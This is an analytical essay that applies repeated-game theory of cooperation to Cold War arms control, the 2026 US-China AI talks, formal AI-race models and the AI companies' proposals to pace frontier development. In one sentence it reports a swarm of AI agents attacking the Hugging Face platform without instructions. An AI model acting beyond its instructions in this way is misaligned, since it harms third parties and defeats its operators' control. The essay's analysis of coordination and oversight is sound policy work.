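The United States and the Soviet Union succeeded in limiting missile defences. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and a protocol of 1974 reduced this to one site. A nationwide defence needs very large radars, which take years to build and which satellites can photograph long before they work. In 1983 American satellites found such a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in a location that the treaty prohibited. It was still unfinished in 1989, when the Soviet government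 admitted the violation. The United States had detected the violation well before it could benefit the Soviet Union, as Axelrod's condition requires, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. But missile defences were also expensive and unlikely to stop a full-scale attack, so the temptation to cheat may have been small anyway.

Arms control failed to prevent multiple warheads, which let one missile strike several targets. Each side could observe the other's flight tests, but satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile's nose cone. Once tests had proven a design, a country could fit it to missiles quickly and in secret. A verifiable ban therefore had to come before the tests were complete.

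The United States began testing multiple warheads in 1968 and opened arms talks with the Soviet Union in November 1969. In 1970 the United States proposed a ban on testing and deployment with on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union had long refused. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on production and deployment that still allowed testing, which would have let it catch up technically while the United States was barred from producing the warheads. They agreed on neither proposal, and the Soviet Union tested its own multiple warheads in 1973.

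The detection lag explains why a later ban would have been fragile, but not why the two governments missed the earlier chance. Fearon's account fits that failure better, since each side held out for the version of the ban that suited it. Gowa's account also fits, since the United States was ahead and expected to benefit from its lead.

Efforts to limit anti-satellite weapons had mixed results. Talks in 1978 and 1979 produced no treaty. The Soviet Union announced a moratorium on tests in 1983. The United States destroyed a satellite in a test in 1985, and Congress soon barred further tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union also refrained. Tests were easy to see, but the capability was harder to detect because interceptors built for other purposes can also destroy satellites, and even a few could matter in the first hours of a war.

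Fearon uses spy satellites to illustrate how retaliation might sustain cooperation, since each side can threaten to shoot down the other's satellites if its own are attacked. This threat is strong in peacetime, because both sides will need their satellites in the future. It is much weaker once a government believes war is imminent, because w, the weight it gives to future payoffs, may then be close to zero. That would explain why restraint in testing was possible even though nobody could be confident of restraint in a crisis.

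Weber puts more weight on strategy. In his account, cooperation depended on a version of TIT FOR TAT that he calls enhanced contingent restraint, in which a state forgoes an advantage and makes clear that it will continue to do so only if the other side reciprocates. Going ahead with a weapon to bargain it away later, as the United States did with multiple warheads, did not produce cooperation.

Three cases are too few to separate all these explanations. Nobody measured w in any of them, and an analyst who already knows the outcome can easily infer the length of the shadow of the future from whether the states cooperated. The cases support the narrower claim that an arms limit is easier to sustain when cheating is visible and takes a long time to bring an advantage.

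### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The treaty could be extended only once, for up to five years. The two countries extended it in 2021, and from then on both knew the latest date it could end.

Cooperation under the treaty nevertheless broke down for other reasons. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine, though it said it would respect the treaty's limits. This was the damaging kind of linkage that Axelrod and Keohane had described, because a dispute over the war in Ukraine left both countries with less information about each other's weapons.

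In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. On the day it expired, Donald Trump called instead for a new treaty. Within a week, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

That is close to TIT FOR TAT without a treaty, and it has the same weakness that defeated the ban on multiple warheads. Both countries have missiles that carry fewer warheads than they could hold. Satellites can count silos and submarines, but only inspectors could check how many warheads a particular missile carried. Without inspections, the detection lag is longer and w is lower, even if neither government has become less patient.

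### The US-China AI talks

The United States and China have never agreed on a limit to AI development, but in 2026 they began to discuss AI regularly. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to start talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026). At a meeting in New York that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. The talks did not cover American controls on chip exports (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

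On 26 September, the US and Chinese governments announced the results of Xi's visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

It is unclear whether officials held the November round separately from the leaders' meeting, because there appears to be no public report of such a session. On 17 November, two days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, the governments had still not announced a date for the round, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week earlier, Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting would itself advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release,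 as ChinaTechNews.com (2026) reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. The leaders did discuss AI on 19 November.

The leaders' agreement is also vague. Trump said afterward that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific, describing an agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls more generally for coordination on security risks and for AI to remain under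 human control.

Bessent's version is the closest the talks have come to a rule, but it would be very hard for either side to tell if the other broke it. A satellite can photograph a radar being built in the open over several years, but not the software that chooses a target. The rule may not depend much on the shadow of the future, however, because governments have their own reasons for not letting a machine start a war without them. Fearon notes that a few international agreements, such as air traffic guidelines, largely enforce themselves, and this could be one of them.

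The United States and China clearly expect to meet again, which is one part of Axelrod's condition. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and planned a fourth meeting for mid-December. But w is the weight of the next move, and the moves that matter in an AI race are decisions to train and release more capable systems. The two governments have set no limit on these decisions, so neither has a limit to defect from yet. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the arrangements include no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development. Lonergan therefore treats them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to make rivals less opaque to each other, and not as arms control.

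Such measures could still help by reducing errors. One mistaken defection can trap two TIT FOR TAT players in retaliation, and AI creates new ways to make mistakes. *What Exactly Did China and the US Discuss on AI?* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, retells a CNN report of one such mistake from the spring of 2026. US forces were preparing to board a Chinese cargo ship because an analysis produced with a chatbot had wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. A senior analyst stopped the operation at the last moment. Had they boarded the ship, a fast and trusted channel might have helped the United States convince China that it was a mistake.

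EconoTimes reports that the two governments have not said publicly who would staff the US-China channel for AI incidents, what counts as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical event as an attack. The channel would also do little about deliberate cheating, because each government decides what to report.

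Hopeful observers see the talks as a beginning. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms suggest an effort to make stability more durable than personal diplomacy alone could (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026, *Before the first AI crisis*) want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before they need it. The former American officials whom Chow interviewed valued the talks as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities.

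Of these benefits, reliable information about the other side is the most relevant to Axelrod's condition, because it lets each country detect defection sooner. If the two countries also agreed on how to test advanced models, they would have a common measure for defining a limit. The lack of a limit after a few months proves little, since the Soviet-American talks that began in 1969 took two and a half years to produce their first limits on weapons.

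The payoffs are a more serious reason for doubt. Lonergan recalls Trump saying that "whoever wins AI wins". At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi urged coordination, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. If both governments care mainly about being ahead, they resemble the players with k close to 1, and more frequent meetings will not be enough to make restraint worthwhile.

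Three days before the summit, the United States also tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open after the summit. Keeping these disputes out of the AI dialogue partly protects it from the kind of linkage that damaged New START. But it also prevents the United States from offering access to chips, perhaps its strongest inducement, in return for restraint. Any bargain would also depend on the governments' control over the companies that build the systems, the domestic problem that Gowa raised.

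## AI races: formal models and the companies' pacing proposals

An AI race may end when the first developer to build a sufficiently capable system gains a lead that nobody can reverse. The winner would then have no retaliation to fear, so w, the weight of the next round, would fall towards zero as the end approached, and the developers would face the last-round problem.

The prize also makes cheating more tempting. At the standard payoffs with w = 0.9, unbroken cooperation is worth 30 points, while a defector who faces grim trigger gets 14. If a single defection has some chance of winning the race outright, and winning is worth 100 points, cheating is the better choice once that chance exceeds about 18 per cent, even though w is far above the thresholds of 1/2 and 2/3.

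Early formal models of AI races did not include repetition. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team decides once how much safety to give up for speed, and disaster is more likely the less care the winner took. More teams, and more hostility between them, can increase the danger. So can knowing more about a rival's progress, which Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, describe as an information hazard. A team that moves only once can use such knowledge only to decide how much safety to give up, but in a repeated game it can also use it to detect cheating and respond.

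### Replies to the last-round objection

Nobody knows which training run, if any, would produce a decisive lead, so the players cannot identify the last round. This uncertainty can sustain cooperation only while the end seems far off. Suppose a player values a payoff in the next round at 95 per cent of one today, and each round carries some chance that somebody wins for good. Then w falls below 2/3 when that chance exceeds 30 per cent, and below 1/2 when it exceeds 47 per cent. A government that wrongly believes the end is close will behave the same way as one that is right.

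A lead may also not be decisive. The loser may benefit from the winner's technology or keep enough military power to resist. The game then has further rounds after the "finish", and winning is worth less.

The risk of a shared catastrophe can sustain cooperation without a long shadow of the future. Let a decisive win be worth V, a disaster −D and a mutual pause 0, and let p be the chance that the winner's system causes a disaster. A state that races while its rival pauses can expect (1 − p)V − pD, which is negative when p exceeds V/(V + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the expected payoff is negative at any risk above 10 per cent. T is then lower than R, so grim trigger's threshold, (T − R)/(T − P), is below zero, and cooperation is an equilibrium even in the last round.

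The game is now a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. When one side races, the disaster threatens both anyway, and the other side at least has a chance of winning if it races too. Mutual racing therefore remains an equilibrium, and each side needs good reason to believe that the other will pause if it is to pause itself.

Roussel and colleagues develop a fuller model of two states that choose once between racing and pausing. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, an estimate based on surveys of researchers. If both states fear catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they fear it little, both race, especially when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, the game is sometimes a stag hunt, and sometimes the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. A stable pause is more likely when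 winning brings a smaller advantage, and when there is moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can win.

They concede that the room for a moratorium looks limited now, but argue that it is growing as people come to fear losing control of AI. Much of their evidence for this is open letters and American opinion polls, which are weak evidence about what the two governments believe. Two of the authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

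Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repetition in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the RAND Corporation. Root first models the United States and China in a single round. Cooperation would bring the most growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, as do "wonder weapons" and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that accumulate and threaten everyone, such as misuse or misalignment.

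This is consistent with Axelrod's condition, which makes cooperation possible but not certain, and only between players who cannot eliminate each other. If one side can use its gains from one round to build a weapon that cripples its rival before the next, expecting to meet again is no reason for restraint.

### Fudenberg and Koh's model of racing and pacing

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) combines repeated interaction with a shared disaster. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below 1, and a firm is pacing when it keeps its capability level with that research. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's. A disaster may strike at any time while the more advanced firm is above the level that safety research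 has reached, and it permanently ends both firms' profits.

In the simplest version, disaster arrives at a constant rate λ above the safety level. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), so both firms prefer pacing together to racing together when λ is larger than that. A firm that races alone gains more, (1 − g)α, because its rival is not speeding up. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the gain is 0.5 if both race and 1 if only one does.

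Suppose first that each firm had to pick a speed once and keep to it. These are the payoffs at a discount rate of 3, for firms that start level with each other and with safety:

| Hazard λ | T: race alone | R: both pace | P: both race | S: pace alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.571 | 0.400 | 0.444 | 0.308 | Deadlock |
| 0.75 | 0.444 | 0.400 | 0.364 | 0.267 | Prisoner's dilemma |
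| 1.50 | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.286 | 0.222 | Stag hunt |

Whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous the race is. When the danger is low, as in the AI-race experiment with human players, both firms would rather that they both race than that they both pace themselves. When the danger is high, a firm gains nothing by racing while its rival paces itself, even if the rival never reacts.

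In the full model the firms can change speed whenever they like. If one firm stops pacing, its rival responds by racing at once, so the firm that stopped first gets P instead of T. Fudenberg and Koh prove that pacing can be an equilibrium whenever the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and that racing by both firms remains an equilibrium until the hazard passes (1 − g)α. In the example, both equilibria are possible when the hazard is between 0.5 and 1. The firms would earn more by pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. When the hazard is above 1, a leader facing a rival that always races does better to slow down for a while, because the leader's capability determines the danger to both.

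Neither cutoff contains the discount rate, so patience makes no difference here, whereas in Axelrod's condition it determines whether cooperation can last. It drops out because racing's extra growth and extra risk start together and continue at constant rates. Patience does matter if the hazard rises with the distance above safety, because the worst danger then comes late in a race and patient firms give it more weight, which favours pacing. Faster safety research also favours pacing. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the constant-hazard cutoffs to 0.1 and 0.2.

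Whether firms pause also depends on where they start. At a hazard of 0.75 and a discount rate of 3, two firms that are tied and already above the safety level will pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.085 units of time. Otherwise they race, because they would lose too much by waiting. These units don't correspond to calendar time, but a payoff loses half its value in 0.23 units at this discount rate. A pacing agreement that would have held if the firms had made it early may therefore not hold if they make it later.

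Fudenberg and Koh then add a detection lag. Each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay L, when the rival deploys a model it has developed in private. A firm that cheats gains a lead of (1 − g)L before the other can respond, and keeps it. With a constant hazard, their condition for pacing to survive simplifies to grim trigger's, with the payoffs in the table and with w = e^(−(r − α + βg + λ)L) as the weight of everything after detection, where r is the discount rate. At a hazard of 0.75 the threshold is 0.55, and w falls to that level at a lag of about 0.27. If the discount rate is 2 instead of 3, pacing survives a lag of up to about 0.43. Patience therefore affects how long a lag pacing can survive, even where it doesn't affect whether pacing is possible without a lag. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below 0.5, and can survive any lag if the hazard is 1 or higher.

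The model leaves out a good deal. It has only two firms, which makes cheating easier to punish than it would be with more. It takes the speed of safety research as given, although the companies decide how much of that research to fund and need capable AI systems to study. It also has no finish line, so it does not address the objection about a decisive lead. Nobody can measure λ, so two companies that disagree about the danger may think they are playing different games.

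### What the companies did in 2026

Axelrod suggested five ways to promote cooperation: lengthen the shadow of the future, change the payoffs, teach people to care about each other's welfare, teach reciprocity, and improve players' ability to recognise what others have done. The American AI companies' 2026 proposals touch on all five, some more than others.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the platform Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators.

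In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported on 30 November that the evaluators had started work. He proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing itself. Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving later models during the first 14 days after training. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

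OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. Under this proposal, companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company did not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits in *People must remain in control of the future*.

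None of these steps is a legal duty:

| Step | Whom it binds | Effect on the detection lag |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, by its own promise | Shorter, if rivals learn what the evaluators find |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic, by its own promise | None |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Anthropic, by its own decision | None |
| Publishing pretraining results | Nobody; OpenAI and Anthropic chose to do it | Shorter, for pretraining only |
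| Agreed capability limits | Nobody; a request to other companies | None until there is a limit and a checker |
| Amodei's proposed law | Nobody; a request to lawmakers | Shorter if it passes, through audits and evaluators |

The companies have done most on **recognition**. The evaluators have access similar to an employee's, and they examine how Anthropic trains its models as well as the finished products. Fudenberg and Koh single out this kind of arrangement as a way to shorten or remove the detection lag. But it helps only if the evaluators are free to report what they see, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that they would be. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have government authority, while evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill, and may hope to work there, are closer to Arthur Andersen auditing Enron. One company's evaluators also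 cannot tell it whether a competitor is cheating, so the competitor needs evaluators too.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in November. He accepts that this gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considers shared safety measures more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman would recognise the risk, since a rival can use the same figures both to verify restraint and to see how far behind it is.

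In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's own figures but objected to their use as a limit, because companies could game the measure and it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve problems. A cap on perplexity would push companies to put more effort into that stage. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that freely downloadable models with the same perplexity still improved 52 per cent as fast as the best such models overall. If this holds for the leading companies' models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, and a company could keep racing without breaking the rule.

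**Reciprocity** has begun on a small scale, since Kaplan published Anthropic's figures explicitly in return for OpenAI's. The larger steps are unconditional. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies whatever OpenAI does, so OpenAI loses nothing by ignoring it. For the promise to work like TIT FOR TAT, Anthropic would need to say what it will do if others match it and what it will do if they don't.

There is still a case for starting small, because a company can wait a fortnight to see how its rivals respond without risking much, whereas pausing alone for a year may lose it too much to recover. But such a short wait also offers little protection. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

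Axelrod recommended lengthening the shadow of the future by dividing large decisions into many small ones, so that a single betrayal gains too little to be worthwhile. OpenAI's series of limits would do this if the limits were close together. A waiting period could also help by slowing the growth of the lead a company gains by cheating. If AI doubles the speed at which a company can pull ahead, a month of secrecy gives it twice the lead, and a once-tolerable delay in detection may become too long.

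**Changing the payoffs** is mainly up to governments, which can fine a company for racing or make it pay for the harm it causes. Amodei argues that companies can also do it through a "race to the top", in which recruits and customers reward the safer company and its rivals then copy it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this works only if the company stays near the front, which encourages everyone else to race as well.

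In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm is easier to keep pacing if it has **concern for others**, meaning that it minds the harm to society as well as its lost profits. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future. Outsiders can judge such concern only by what the company gives up for it. OpenAI says that it paused work on its most capable models in September and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Karpf thinks Amodei's worry is genuine but secondary to commercial ambition, since it did not delay Anthropic's plans to go public.

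### When cooperation should fail

Axelrod thought some cooperation was undesirable. Companies that fix prices also face a prisoner's dilemma, and the public is better off if they defect. Regular contact, published figures and prompt retaliation would help sustain a cartel as much as they would help sustain a safety agreement. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

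Critics such as the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, whom Fudenberg and Koh cite, warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Karpf makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, which was ahead in the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down.

Fudenberg and Koh's model cannot settle this, because it includes the firms' profits but not the effects on their customers. It does show that what is good for the firms may not be safe, since under some conditions both can earn more by taking turns developing beyond the safety level than by pacing. It also suggests a way to tell restraint from protection. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader waits while the firm behind races until it draws level. Amodei, however, presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An agreement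 that held every company to the same rate of progress would preserve the leader's advantage, and the companies behind would have good reason to refuse it.
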